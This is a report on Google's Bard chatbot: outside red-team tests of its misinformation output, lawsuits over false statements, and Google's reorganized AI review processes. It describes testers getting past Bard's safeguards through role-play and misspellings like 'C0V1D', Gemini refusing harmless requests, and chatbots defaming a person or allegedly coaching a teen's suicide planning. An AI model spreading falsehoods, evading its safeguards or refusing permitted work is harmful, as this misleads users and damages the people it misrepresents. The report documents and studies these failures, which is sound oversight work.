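People outside Google could test Bard from March 21, 2023. Gennai's team had documented three dangers of chatbots: false information, emotional attachment and help with mass harassment. The two reviewers who assessed Bard also objected to dangerous statements. Within a week of the release, a reporter confirmed that Bard gave false information. Outsiders later showed that Bard could produce some of the other text the reviewers feared, but there is very little evidence that it hurt anyone.

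### The terms of the release

At first Google gave access only to people in the United States and Britain who had joined a waiting list, and it gave no date for a general release. Users could ask a limited number of questions in each session but could start as many sessions as they liked, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google starts opening access to its Bard chatbot* (2023). The cap kept conversations short but didn't limit how many questions about diving or medicine one person could ask. The waiting list did limit how many people Bard could mislead, but Silicon Republic reported that by mid-July Google had opened Bard in around 180 countries and was adding the European Union and Brazil.

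Google also filtered Bard's replies. In its report for 2023, Google described a policy for all its generative AI products that banned hate speech, harassment and content that helps people obtain dangerous goods, with exceptions for material of educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. It is unclear how much of this policy applied in March. A wrong answer about scuba diving would break only a looser guideline that answers should be based on authoritative facts.

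Google relied mostly on users to catch ordinary mistakes, with the help of the pop-up warning and the "Google it" button. Bard also offered up to three drafts of a reply. Hsiao and Collins presented these as a choice of starting points, but comparing them could also expose errors, because a model that lacks a fact may fill the gap differently each time. Liedtke (2023) described such a case in *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*. He had asked Bard for a short story about Elizabeth Holmes, the disgraced head of the blood-testing company Theranos. In one draft, the jury convicted her on every charge. The actual jury convicted her on four, acquitted her on four and could not agree on three. Another draft gave the four convictions correctly but left out the acquittals. A reader who compared the drafts could have seen that at least one was wrong, but would have had to look elsewhere to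 find out which.

### A tamer chatbot than Bing

Liedtke, an Associated Press reporter, tested Bard for several hours and published his account six days after the release. Bard got most of the basic facts about him right, but named the wrong university and invented a career for him at three famous newspapers. Google had warned of plausible errors like these.

Liedtke also found Bard funny but "tamer than Bing." Microsoft's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had compared one of his AP colleagues to Hitler and urged a New York Times journalist to end his marriage. Liedtke saw nothing as disturbing from Bard. He suggested that Google had deliberately made it tame because an erratic chatbot could damage the reputation its search business depended on.

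This supports the employees who told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its competitors, at least in avoiding hostile or manipulative conversation. However, one reporter's afternoon with a chatbot is not enough to tell how often it misbehaves. A calm tone also doesn't make an answer true, and it may make a false one easier to believe.

### Tests with false stories

Two organizations tested Bard more systematically soon after its release. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked it to write about each of 100 false stories already circulating online. In many of the requests, NewsGuard asked Bard to write in the voice of a known source of misinformation. Bard produced false text about 76 of the stories and debunked the rest, according to *Google's Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories* (2023), a Bloomberg report in The Star.

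The other test is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat*. Researchers at the nonprofit drew up 100 false and potentially harmful claims on nine themes and spent up to 15 minutes on each, trying to get Bard to promote it. They succeeded with 96. Bard added no disclaimer in 78 of these cases, and in the other 18 it followed the false text with a note, such as one saying that no evidence supported it. Without any disclaimer, it promoted all ten false claims about climate change and 19 of 20 general conspiracy theories, but only half of the claims about vaccines and half of those about race.

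Brewster and Sadeghi (2023), in *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation*, repeated NewsGuard's test in August with 100 different stories.

| Test | Chatbot | False stories written, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January 2023 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 80 |
| NewsGuard, March 2023 | ChatGPT-4 | 100 |
| NewsGuard, spring 2023 | Bard | 76 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, spring 2023 | Bard | 96, including 18 with a disclaimer |
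| Brewster and Sadeghi, August 2023 | ChatGPT-4 | 98 |
| Brewster and Sadeghi, August 2023 | Bard | 80 |

Bard did clearly better than ChatGPT-4 in both of NewsGuard's comparisons. Its lead over ChatGPT-3.5 was four stories in 100, which could easily be chance. In August, Brewster and Sadeghi found that Bard hedged more and was somewhat better at refusing well-known myths. Bard refused three times to write a post accusing the furniture retailer Wayfair of child trafficking, while ChatGPT-4 complied on the second attempt.

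The results of 76 and 78 for Bard are close, but the testers may have counted differently. In August NewsGuard counted any reply with false information as a failure, even if Bard then debunked it. By that rule the center's figure would be 96. The center's researchers also had up to 15 minutes for each claim, whereas NewsGuard's analysts never took more than three attempts when they succeeded in August. The scores therefore depend partly on how hard the testers tried.

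Brewster and Sadeghi concluded that neither company had made progress since the spring, but their samples were too small to rule out a modest improvement. With 100 stories in each round, Bard's true failure rate could have fallen by up to about seven percentage points or risen by up to about fifteen.

The tests mainly show how little effort a propagandist needed to get falsehoods from Bard. Because the testers set out to obtain falsehoods, these figures don't measure how often Bard's ordinary answers were false. The center found that Bard usually refused or disagreed when asked simple questions about the same claims, but role-play and small changes in spelling got around its safeguards. Bard was far more likely to write misinformation about Covid-19 when researchers spelled it "C0V1D," which suggests that Google's protections depended partly on keywords.

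Google told Bloomberg that Bard was an early experiment that could give inaccurate or inappropriate information, and that it would act against hateful, dangerous or illegal content. Its spokesman Robert Ferrara said Google's policies prohibited people from using Bard to misinform others. That rule gives Google grounds to act against users who break it, but it does not make the model refuse their requests. Max Kreminski, an AI researcher at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg that penalizing every kind of falsehood was like "an infinitely large game of whack-a-mole."

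Chatbots continued to repeat false claims after Bard. In August 2025 tests on news topics, ten leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, did so an average of 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). They had declined to answer in about 31% of the earlier tests but no longer did so. Declining to answer avoids some errors but makes the product less useful, so the error rate depends partly on what a company lets its chatbot try to answer.

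### Robby Starbuck's lawsuit

The best-documented complaint that Bard's false statements harmed someone is a lawsuit that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, filed against Google in Delaware in October 2025. He estimates the damages at more than $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law. Google's spokesman Jose Castaneda told Carrier Management (2025) that most of the claims concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had worked to address in 2023. He added that a creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading.

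The judge's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists the 22 statements over which Starbuck is suing, including invented accusations of sexual assault and invented criminal convictions. Google does not contend that any of them is true. All of them date from August to October 2025, at least 18 months after Google renamed Bard, although Claims Journal (2026) presented the case as one about Bard.

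According to the complaint, Starbuck discovered in December 2023 that Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He complained publicly to Google, and an employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. If this is accurate, it weakens the argument that a company can release a chatbot and fix its mistakes as people report them, because Google had a specific report and an employee working on it, and she still failed to solve the problem.

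On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case, so it can now move to the exchange of evidence. She did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware court takes the complaint's factual claims as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. She let stand his claim that false statements had reached 2,843,917 users, although the number came from Google's chatbot. Because Starbuck is treating himself as a public figure for this motion, he will have to prove that people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Adams allowed him to use the complaints about Bard as possible evidence of that knowledge.

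Adams also left open how much Google's warnings matter, because she did not know their wording or who had seen them. Google had argued that no reasonable person would rely on its chatbot after reading them. In an earlier Georgia case, OpenAI won partly because the evidence showed that its user had seen such warnings. Even if the warnings protect Google in court, they may not stop people from believing what they read about someone.

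### Attachment, harassment and dangerous advice

According to its report for 2023, Google tested Bard for situations in which people might mistake it for a human, then limited its use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human. These limits either came after the release or worked poorly at first. In March 2023 Bard told Liedtke that it had been listening to the debut album of the band Wet Leg "a lot lately" and named its favorite songs. It also wrote him a sonnet declaring undying love, though he had asked for a Shakespearean sonnet, and those are usually about love.

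There appears to be no documented case of someone coming to harm through attachment to Bard, but a lawsuit over its successor, Gemini, makes the concern look more serious. A North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school Chromebook, drew her into a life-threatening obsession and coached her in planning suicide. *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the case reached a federal court in California in early November 2026. The court has not yet tested these allegations, and they concern a product several years newer than the one Google's staff reviewed.

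On harassment, the Center for Countering Digital Hate showed that Bard would write hostile posts in the style of Facebook and Twitter. One claimed that immigrants exploit the welfare system and carried the hashtag "#PutTheBritishPeopleFirst." Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University, told Bloomberg that chatbots make it cheaper to write misinformation in the voice of a particular community. A harassment campaign also needs accounts, targets and people to run it, and neither test found a campaign that had used Bard. Brewster and Sadeghi found Russian and Chinese state media citing ChatGPT, not Bard, as an authority for false claims.

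Dangerous advice was the most serious objection and the one that outsiders examined least. Neither organization tested Bard on landing a plane or scuba diving, the subjects that had alarmed employees. Some of the text the center obtained could hurt a reader who trusted it, such as a recommendation that struggling gay people try conversion therapy. But the researchers had worked to get such replies, while Google's employees were worried about people who asked sincere questions. Nobody appears to have publicly documented an injury from following Bard's advice.

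### The Irish regulator and the European launch

An outside regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, delayed Bard's launch in the EU. The commission supervises how Google handles personal data because the company's EU headquarters is in Dublin. Google told the commission in May 2023 that it intended to launch Bard in the EU in June. Silicon Republic reported that days before the planned launch, the commission had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment. This assessment is a company's written analysis of a project's privacy risks, and EU law requires one for high-risk uses of personal data.

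The commission sent Google a list of questions, and its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said Bard would "not now launch this week." Google said it wanted to expand Bard responsibly and had been talking with privacy regulators to address their questions, according to RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission delays rollout of Google's 'Bard' AI tool*. Bard opened in the EU on July 13, about a month late. By then Google had made its use of data more transparent and changed the controls for users, Doyle told The Irish Times (2023). It had also agreed to review Bard and report to the commission after three months. The changes included letting users opt out of data collection, Fortune (2023) wrote, citing Reuters.

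The decision to pause the launch was formally Google's, but the company had reason to take the commission's questions seriously because Italy's regulator had temporarily banned ChatGPT that March. OpenAI restored the service within a month, after adding warnings and an opt-out, according to DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU*. Google's own reviewers lacked the commission's leverage, since their director could change their assessment before executives saw it.

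When Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2023), wrote to Google on June 15, 2023, to ask for any impact assessments of Bard, people in Britain had already been using the chatbot for 12 weeks. The office also asked how Google kept false personal information out of the training data and whether it had assessed how likely children were to use Bard. It could compel Google to answer and fine the company for refusing.

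The Irish intervention was about privacy, and none of the reported changes would have made Bard's advice on diving safer. It also left privacy questions unsettled. In 2024 the commission opened an inquiry into whether PaLM 2, the model behind Bard by June 2023, had complied with EU data protection law. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google’s AI models* describes the inquiry. Google postponed the launch for a month, made changes and still released the product, so a delay in March would not necessarily have meant giving up on Bard.

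### Judging the decision by its results

Bard's errors after its release do not prove that Google should have blocked it. Pichai and the reviewers had both expected mistakes, and whether Bard's benefits outweighed its risks depended partly on what people would have used instead. A propagandist without Bard could have turned to ChatGPT-4, which wrote all 100 false stories in NewsGuard's test, so blocking Bard would have done little to prevent such misuse. The case for blocking it was stronger for people who would otherwise have used an ordinary search, but none of the tests compared Bard's answers with search results.

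The lack of recorded injuries doesn't prove the reviewers wrong, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people each ask Bard ten questions on which a wrong answer could hurt them, and that one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. If one in 100 of those 1,000 dangerous answers leads to an injury, ten people get hurt. If only one injury in 20 is publicly blamed on a chatbot, the expected number of reports is 0.5, and there is about a 60% chance of none. False statements about people can go unnoticed too. Even though Starbuck is a public figure, he didn't discover what Bard was writing about him until nine months after its release.

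The product also kept changing. Bard ran on LaMDA in March, on PaLM 2 by June and partly on Gemini from December, so a test in August is little evidence about the version the reviewers wanted to stop. Google released that version with a waiting list, warnings and, by Gennai's account, stronger guardrails. If the reviewers' objections led to any of these protections, the objections may have helped prevent injuries, so the absence of injuries may not show that the reviewers were wrong.

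## How the responsible-AI teams were reorganized, 2022–2024

Between 2022 and April 2024, Google moved both of the groups that outsiders called its AI ethics team. Gennai's reviewers, two of whom had objected to Bard, moved to the compliance office, and at least part of the team later moved to Trust and Safety. Croak's researchers stayed in Google Research until April 2024, then joined Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's AI models. Google did not explain in its announcements what happened to Gennai's job, so the later history of her team comes partly from conference biographies and one anonymous former employee.

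### The compliance office

The first reorganization came in 2022. In its report for that year, Google wrote that it had expanded the Responsible Innovation team and "recently moved it" into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google presented this as a sign that its AI governance was maturing. It gave no month, so it is unclear whether the move came before or after ChatGPT's release.

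A compliance office makes sure that a company obeys the law and its own rules. Reviewers working in one could reach every product area, and their requests might carry more weight than advice from a separate ethics team. However, compliance work is better suited to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a team has completed a required privacy form, than to matters of judgment, such as whether a chatbot's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

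The move probably did not change who was in charge at the top. Kent Walker already oversaw Google's compliance affairs in 2017, according to Stanford Law School's *Kent Walker* (2017), and his title then also included Trust and Safety. Walker, who later pressed the review council to speed up, had been responsible for both of the reviewers' new departments for years.

### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

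In April 2023, weeks after Bard's release, Google combined Google Research's Brain team with DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the new unit would help the company build more capable AI "more safely and responsibly." Hassabis became the unit's chief executive. Jeff Dean, who had led AI research, became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai.

Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, along with fields such as algorithms, quantum computing and health. Google Research now reported to James Manyika, who also ran the company's Technology and Society teams. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Croak's organization, told Tech Brew (2022) that Google had formed the organization from five or six teams before May 2021. Google had also moved the accessibility team to another part of the company.

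The merger separated these researchers from many of the people whose work they studied. Brain had produced Meena, and until April 2023 Brain's engineers and Croak's fairness specialists both belonged to Google Research. Afterwards the engineers worked for Hassabis and the fairness specialists worked for Manyika. Pichai and Hassabis did not explain why responsible AI stayed in Google Research when the new unit was meant to make AI more responsible.

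### The move into Trust and Safety

Where Gennai's reviewers went next is less certain. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees on April 18, 2024, Pichai wrote that Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team. He did not name these teams or say when they had moved.

Gennai's team was probably one of them. The former employee told Fox Business that the compliance office and the Trust and Safety teams under Walker had absorbed it. Reena Jana's job titles support this. In March 2022, she signed a Google blog post about Gennai and Croak as head of content and partnerships in Responsible Innovation. Her speaker biography for the 2024 SXSW festival listed her as head of AI transparency in Trust and Safety. Her move does not prove that most of her colleagues went with her.

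Trust and Safety was already working on generative AI. In November 2023, Doshi told US senators in *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google* (Doshi, 2023) that its teams were drawing on decades of experience to anticipate and test for problems such as hallucinations. The move also returned some of the reviewers' work to the division where it had begun. Gennai had come from Trust and Safety, and Machine Learning Week, a conference at which she spoke, credited her with founding a team for ethical machine learning there before she started Responsible Innovation.

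The two jobs still differed because Trust and Safety looked mainly for abuse and policy violations, while an AI Principles reviewer also had to consider whether a product should exist in its proposed form, even if everyone used it honestly and its answers broke no rules.

### Pichai's reasons for the changes

In the same note, Pichai announced that the Responsible AI research teams would join Google DeepMind. Google was also moving its remaining model-building teams there from Google Research. He said the changes to the responsibility teams were meant to bring the researchers closer to the models, make accountability clearer, and increase testing.

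Responsible-AI researchers can do more when they work closely with model developers, who make many of the choices that affect a chatbot's behavior before a product team receives the model. A researcher who finds a bias early can ask for different training data or change how developers tune the model. Once the model is in a product, the easiest remedy is often a filter, which catches only the problems its designers anticipated. Google's 2023 merger had put the researchers and most of the model builders under different executives, and the 2024 move partly reversed that separation.

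In February 2024, Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and Google switched the feature off. In an explanation quoted by Fox Business, Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that engineers had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Both faults came from attempts to make it fairer or safer. Fairness researchers working beside these engineers might have caught the inaccuracies sooner, but only if they had tested historical subjects as well as checking for too little diversity.

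Pichai's argument about accountability has some support from a former employee who criticized Google harshly. The former employee complained that nobody could make the generative AI team work with the fairness team, because the two had different leaders. After the move, Hassabis was in charge of both the Responsible AI researchers and the people building the models, so he could order a test that a product team might once have refused, and he would clearly be responsible if he didn't.

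Pichai promised to invest more in Trust and Safety's evaluations and in red teams, which run adversarial tests. He also said Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features. He gave no budget or staff numbers.

Pichai also presented the whole reorganization, which included phones and other devices, as a way to "simplify decisions and help us work better and faster." A simpler structure can help a reviewer find who can fix a problem, but it can also remove someone who might have objected. Pichai did not explain in his note what would happen when a responsibility team wanted more time than a launch allowed.

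SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024) cited a Business Insider report that the changes gave Hassabis much more power and might reduce disputes between teams over computing resources. It described the Responsible AI teams as mainly writing rules for safe and ethical AI, which overstates their authority because their role was advisory.

The table lists the changes in order.

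| Date | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | A central team, department not stated | Office of Compliance and Integrity, under Walker |
| April 2023 | Brain team | Google Research, under Dean | Google DeepMind, under Hassabis |
| April 2023 | Responsible AI research teams | Google Research, under Dean | Google Research, under Manyika |
| By April 2024 | "Other responsibility teams," probably including some or all of Gennai's reviewers | For the reviewers, the compliance office | Trust and Safety, under Walker |
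| April 2024 | Responsible AI research teams | Google Research, under Manyika | Google DeepMind, under Hassabis |

### When Gennai stopped leading the team

Gennai was still director of Responsible Innovation in January 2023, when she and Croak signed their joint post, and she kept the job for at least three months after the Bard launch. On June 20, 2023, she gave the keynote listed in Machine Learning Week's *Maturing AI Governance and Ethics Practices* (2023), and the conference introduced her as head of Responsible Innovation in Google's Global Affairs division, which Walker ran.

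In early 2024 Fox Business called Jen Gennai the "then-Director" and wrote that Google had disbanded her team. She therefore probably gave up the post between late June 2023 and early 2024. The Berlin conference re:publica (2024) still introduced her as the team's leader that May, but its text closely matches her old author page on Google's blog, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, so the organizers had most likely reused it. The Fox Business evidence is better, though it comes from a single article whose main source disliked her.

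Giving up the team did not necessarily mean leaving Google, since she could have stayed on in another role. Compliance Week's *Boards eager for AI adoption, but governance lags* describes her as a former Google leader and a partner at the consultancy T3, where she heads work on responsible AI and AI risk. In April 2025 the podcast *Leading Transformational Change* linked to T3's website in its notes for an interview with her, so she had probably left Google by then. These sources do not explain why she gave up the team or whether the dispute over Bard contributed.

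It is also unclear who took over Gennai's work. Pichai's note did not name a successor. Laurie Richardson, who was vice president of Trust and Safety in 2024, would have been in charge of any reviewers who joined her division, but that does not mean she took on Gennai's duties. Nor is it clear how large Gennai's team was at the time, how its staff were divided between departments or whether anyone else left. The headcount that Jana gave in 2022 combined Gennai's team with Croak's.

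### The job cuts in Trust and Safety

Google was cutting jobs in Trust and Safety while giving it more to do. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported on March 1 that the company was laying off fewer than 10 of the about 250 people in its trust and safety solutions group. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that none of those affected worked directly on Gemini.

The reorganization came while Google was dealing with the backlash over Gemini's pictures. A manager had emailed Trust and Safety staff asking for volunteers to stand by over the weekend to test the chatbot, and one source called the division's workload overwhelming. Pichai told employees that week that people were "working around the clock" to fix Gemini's answers and that many of them had already improved.

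Google told Bloomberg that it was simplifying its structures and investing in its biggest priorities. It said the changes would help the group support AI products and eventually add more trust and safety jobs. A company can cut some jobs while adding others, and such a small number of layoffs is weak evidence that Google was abandoning safety work. Bloomberg did not report whether any of the people laid off had worked for Gennai.

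Bloomberg also reported that some staff who worked on AI safety and accuracy had felt demoralized and less influential over the previous year, as Google released products faster. This is more relevant to the reviewers than the number of layoffs, because Google could have kept every reviewer and still given their objections less weight.

### The loss of an independent center

A central review team can compare products from across the company and apply the same standard to all of them, which is hard to do when its members work in different departments. Its staff also don't depend on any one product for their careers. A reviewer who works for the people behind a launch has a personal reason to let it go ahead, because by the former employee's account, promotion at Google depended on launching new products: "You want to get promoted, you have to launch and you have to land."

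This criticism applies less to Gennai's reviewers than to Croak's researchers. The reviewers moved to the compliance office and Trust and Safety, neither of which builds chatbots, so they did not start working for the developers they assessed. They had not been very independent before the move either, as Gennai's changes to the Bard assessment showed. They may have lost a shared team and a director in the reorganization, but not a right to stop launches, which they had already lacked in the most important case, Bard.

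The researchers moved into the unit whose models they studied. Their new chief executive was responsible for making Gemini competitive, and he would hear about any flaws that might delay it. The researchers had not had a veto before the move, but a critical paper about a Google model would now embarrass their own unit. But Google had asked Gebru to withdraw her paper when her team was in Google Research, so the old arrangement had not protected unwelcome findings either.

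Pichai ended his April 2024 note by warning that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics." He also said that its culture of open discussion was important to preserve. The warning did not mention product reviews, but people who had been told not to get in the way of generative AI could reasonably wonder whether a safety objection would be treated as open discussion or as disruption.

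Google later reversed part of the arrangement. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to the global affairs organization in early September. It is unclear how many of them had come from Google Research in 2024. Some people at Google worried that working closer to the company's lobbyists would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Hassabis was also stepping down as head of DeepMind to become its chairman, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026).

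Pichai's main reason for the 2024 move was closeness to the models. The 2026 move weakens that reason, unless closeness had stopped mattering. It also shows why changing departments cannot by itself make a team independent. Developers want to release their models, and a public policy department has to defend the company to governments, so a damaging assessment could hurt both.

### Whether reviews turned toward business risk

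Google disputes the former employee's claim that its risk assessments shifted their focus from harm to users toward risk to the business. The claim is about enterprise risk management, in which a company lists what could damage it, ranks those risks and assigns people to deal with each one. Such a list can include harm to users, but often because that harm could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity.

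Ranking risks by Google's expected losses can therefore give a different order from ranking them by harm to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's advice on diving injures ten people a year, that each injury does $1 million of harm, and that one injury in 20 leads to a successful claim for that amount. The harm to users is $10 million a year, but Google should expect to pay only $500,000. Suppose also that an embarrassing picture of a politician does $100,000 of harm to people and costs Google $5 million in lost business. Reviewers concerned with users would deal with the diving advice before the picture, while those concerned with Google's losses would do the reverse.

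The former employee said that Google was willing to release generative AI as long as it did not produce child sexual abuse material or harm a politician in a way that might affect the company's image.

Google's own reports confirm that its AI reviews moved closer to enterprise risk management, its system for managing business risk. In 2022 the reviewers' framework drew on that system and took account of coming regulation in the United States and the European Union. In its report for 2023, Google wrote that it was "increasingly integrating" its AI reviews into the system, which would provide the basis for "first-line reviews," the initial checks on a product, and help Google comply with laws and standards.

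The same reports contradict the stronger claim that reviewers had stopped considering effects on users. The 2022 framework gave priority to a product's effects on people. A year later Google wrote that reviews covered unfair bias, stereotypes and misinformation, and that it hired outside experts to assess effects on human rights where appropriate. It also listed "poor product experiences" among the harms, which matter both to users and to Google's sales. But these are Google's descriptions of what reviewers should consider, and a reviewer could still rank a harm to users by its cost to the company.

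Google's parent company, Alphabet, came closest to the former employee's wording in April 2024, when it told shareholders that good risk management depends on how well it deals with "risks posed to the company by our AI activities" (Alphabet, 2024). A company writing to its shareholders will naturally emphasize risks to their investment. But Alphabet also said it was important to consider a technology's consequences before releasing it, and listed child safety and human rights among the risks its board's audit committee might have to consider.

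Alphabet was answering a proposal from shareholders led by Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund. They wanted the audit committee's charter to make the committee explicitly responsible for overseeing AI and ensuring that management carried out the AI Principles. They argued that it was unclear how the board resolved conflicts between the Principles and Alphabet's financial goals. Alphabet opposed the change because the committee already oversaw AI as part of its general work on risk, but it did not explain how the board would choose between a profitable product and a safer one.

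The Bard assessment is the best evidence against an early or complete shift toward business risk in Google's assessments. The reviewers had joined the compliance office in 2022, yet the two who objected to Bard in March 2023 were worried about its users. If the assessments did shift, either the change came later or these two reviewers ignored it. Comparing assessments from before and after the reorganization would settle the question, but Google has not published them.

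Closer ties to enterprise risk management could also have helped the reviewers. Google said the system included "systems of record," which should track a case better than the form without alerts that the former employee described. The audit committee oversees enterprise risk management, so a danger recorded there could reach the board. The system would have kept a director from deleting a recommendation only if directors could not edit its records.

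### Whether Google abolished the review team

Google can reorganize a team by moving it intact, splitting it between departments, cutting its staff or closing it. Fox Business described Responsible Innovation as "disbanded," which could mean either that Google split up the team or that it ended the team's work.

Both Pichai and SiliconANGLE described the Responsible AI research teams' transfer to DeepMind, and neither mentioned job losses or a division of the staff.

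Responsible Innovation moved in 2022 and was probably split afterwards. The former employee said that two departments absorbed the team, and Google wrote in its report for 2023 that it was working to integrate and expand its AI Principles operations "across different functions." In that report Google referred mostly to "AI governance teams," whereas a year earlier it had described Responsible Innovation as the central team. The former employee could also have meant that the whole team moved twice, first to the compliance office and then to Trust and Safety.

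There is little evidence about whether the team shrank. It is unclear whether the January 2023 layoffs included any of Gennai's staff, and the 2024 cuts affected a Trust and Safety group that may have had none of her former staff.

Google probably abolished Responsible Innovation as a separate team. Fox Business reported it, Gennai had given up her post, and at least one senior member had a new title in another division. But the evidence does not support the claim that Google abolished AI Principles reviews. The company counted more than 500 of them in 2023, and SXSW still listed Jana as a member of the central AI Principles review body in 2024. Many of these reviews may have taken place before Gennai's team broke up, so the total is weak evidence of how thoroughly its successors worked.

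## How Google has reviewed AI launches since the reorganization

Google would now conduct two reviews of a chatbot like Bard, one of the language model behind it and one of the product built on that model. Google DeepMind handles the model review, and central reviewers and product departments handle the product review. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes this division. Google updated the report after renaming Bard as Gemini. Nearly all the evidence about the newer process comes from Google's own documents, and there appears to be no inside account like the one for Bard to check them against.

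### The review of a model

The review starts while developers are still working on the model. For the first Gemini models, DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team wrote an assessment of the benefits and harms that the models' abilities could lead to. This team was separate from Gennai's similarly named Responsible Innovation team and assessed models rather than products. The team considered hateful and violent content, harm to children, stereotypes and the use of Gemini for surveillance, and it drew on published research, including the harms taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues.

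DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the assessment. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes the council as a panel of senior DeepMind experts who review the company's work on ethical and safety grounds. The council could also prompt new research. When reviews of early models that handled both text and images showed a need for better measures of bias, DeepMind's researchers developed new tests.

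Google's developers regularly run development evaluations on each model and use the results to improve it. Before a release, a group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations with questions the developers have never seen, and shares only general findings with them. The secrecy matters because a model can learn to pass a test without becoming much safer. Suppose a hypothetical model gives dangerous replies to 10% of 1,000 test questions, and its developers tune it on those questions until the figure drops to 1%. The people approving the release need to know how it does on new questions, where it might still fail 6% of the time.

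In its text tests of the first Gemini models, Google wrote hostile prompts in 12 languages and switched off the filters that normally protect users. It reported that violations had fallen from one version to the next, and that medical advice and harassment had the most room for improvement, but gave no rates. Google had also tuned the models against about 20 types of harm, including "suggesting dangerous behavior." That category is broad enough to include the advice on flying and scuba diving that had alarmed Bard's testers. However, Google's prompts were meant to provoke bad replies, while a diver could be hurt by a wrong answer to a sincere question. Weidinger and colleagues also acknowledged that most tests examine a model in isolation, so they don't show whether a user would believe a false answer or notice the mistake.

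This procedure would make it harder to repeat what happened to the Bard assessment, which Gennai changed before senior leaders saw it, because the council looked at measurements from a separate group. A manager can describe a 6% failure rate favorably but cannot turn it into 1% by rewording a paragraph. The measurements are less useful if nobody has decided beforehand what rate is too high. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) said that the company's open Gemma models had scored within "acceptable thresholds" on child safety, stereotypes and other risks, but it did not give the thresholds.

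Google is more specific about catastrophic risks. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, it tests whether a model is approaching set levels of ability at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The framework does not cover harms such as bad diving advice from a chatbot, so it would not have helped the reviewers who objected to Bard.

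### Who approves a model's release

Google has described the council's power in different ways. *Imagen 3* (2024), the paper on a later version of Google's image generator, says the council reviewed a model's test results before launch "to make release decisions." *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says, more weakly, that the council "informs release decisions." Google (2025) wrote in its April 2025 answers to an OECD questionnaire that the council's decisions "inform releases."

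A body that makes release decisions can block a release, while a body that informs them may only give advice. The difference could be loose wording, because engineers wrote the papers mainly to describe their models. It could also mean that a more senior executive considered the council's verdict along with others.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) more clearly describes the role of a different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases." This wording suggests that a model cannot be released without the forum's consent. Google did not name the forum's members, explain how they settle disagreements or give an example of a model they had rejected.

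The forum may have taken over the council's role in releases without replacing it entirely. Google's undated policy page *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* still mentions working with the Responsibility and Safety Council on robot safety. The page links to the 2026 report, so Google was still using the council's name after introducing the forum. It is unclear whether the forum's work changed in September 2026, when DeepMind's AI responsibility team was due to move to the global affairs organization.

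### The review of an application

Google reviews applications as well as models, because a model that passes its tests can still become part of a risky product. The same model might summarize reports for an engineering company and answer a teenager's questions about dieting, and the second use needs protections that the first doesn't.

At first the AI Principles team reviewed launches. In *Gemini*, Google described the team's risk assessment of Gemini Advanced, the version of the chatbot that ran on its largest model. The description closely follows the one in Bard's system card, including the "deep-dive" testing for safety, accountability and inclusion and the warnings to users. Google may have followed the same procedure twice or reused the text, so the passage is weak evidence of what reviewers did for either product.

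By early 2025, Google's launch requirements depended on what a product did and who would use it. An application that generated sound or video had to mark its output as artificial, and one for minors might need parental supervision. Google also said its Trust and Safety work included a pre-launch risk assessment to identify applications whose risks were great or new enough to need special testing. "Executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI then studied the results and the safeguards before deciding whether to launch.

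A company with hundreds of AI features has to choose which ones to review closely, because experts who look at everything will look at most of it briefly. But a product that someone wrongly classes as routine may miss the special tests that would have exposed the mistake. A general-purpose chatbot would almost certainly get a full examination, while a new button in an email program might not, even if it used the same model.

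In its 2026 report, Google said it divides the work of reviewing AI launches among "centralized expert risk reviews," a software system for managing launches, and several forums for particular kinds of application. It did not describe how the software handles a late or missing review, or what happens when an expert and a product team disagree.

Specialists also run adversarial tests on products before release. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team looks for harmful replies that standard tests miss, and Trust and Safety's child-safety experts wrote hostile prompts for the first Gemini models and judged the replies. The red team had completed more than 150 exercises by February 2025 and did more than 350 in 2025 alone. Testing grew quickly, but Google did not report how many exercises found a serious problem or delayed a product.

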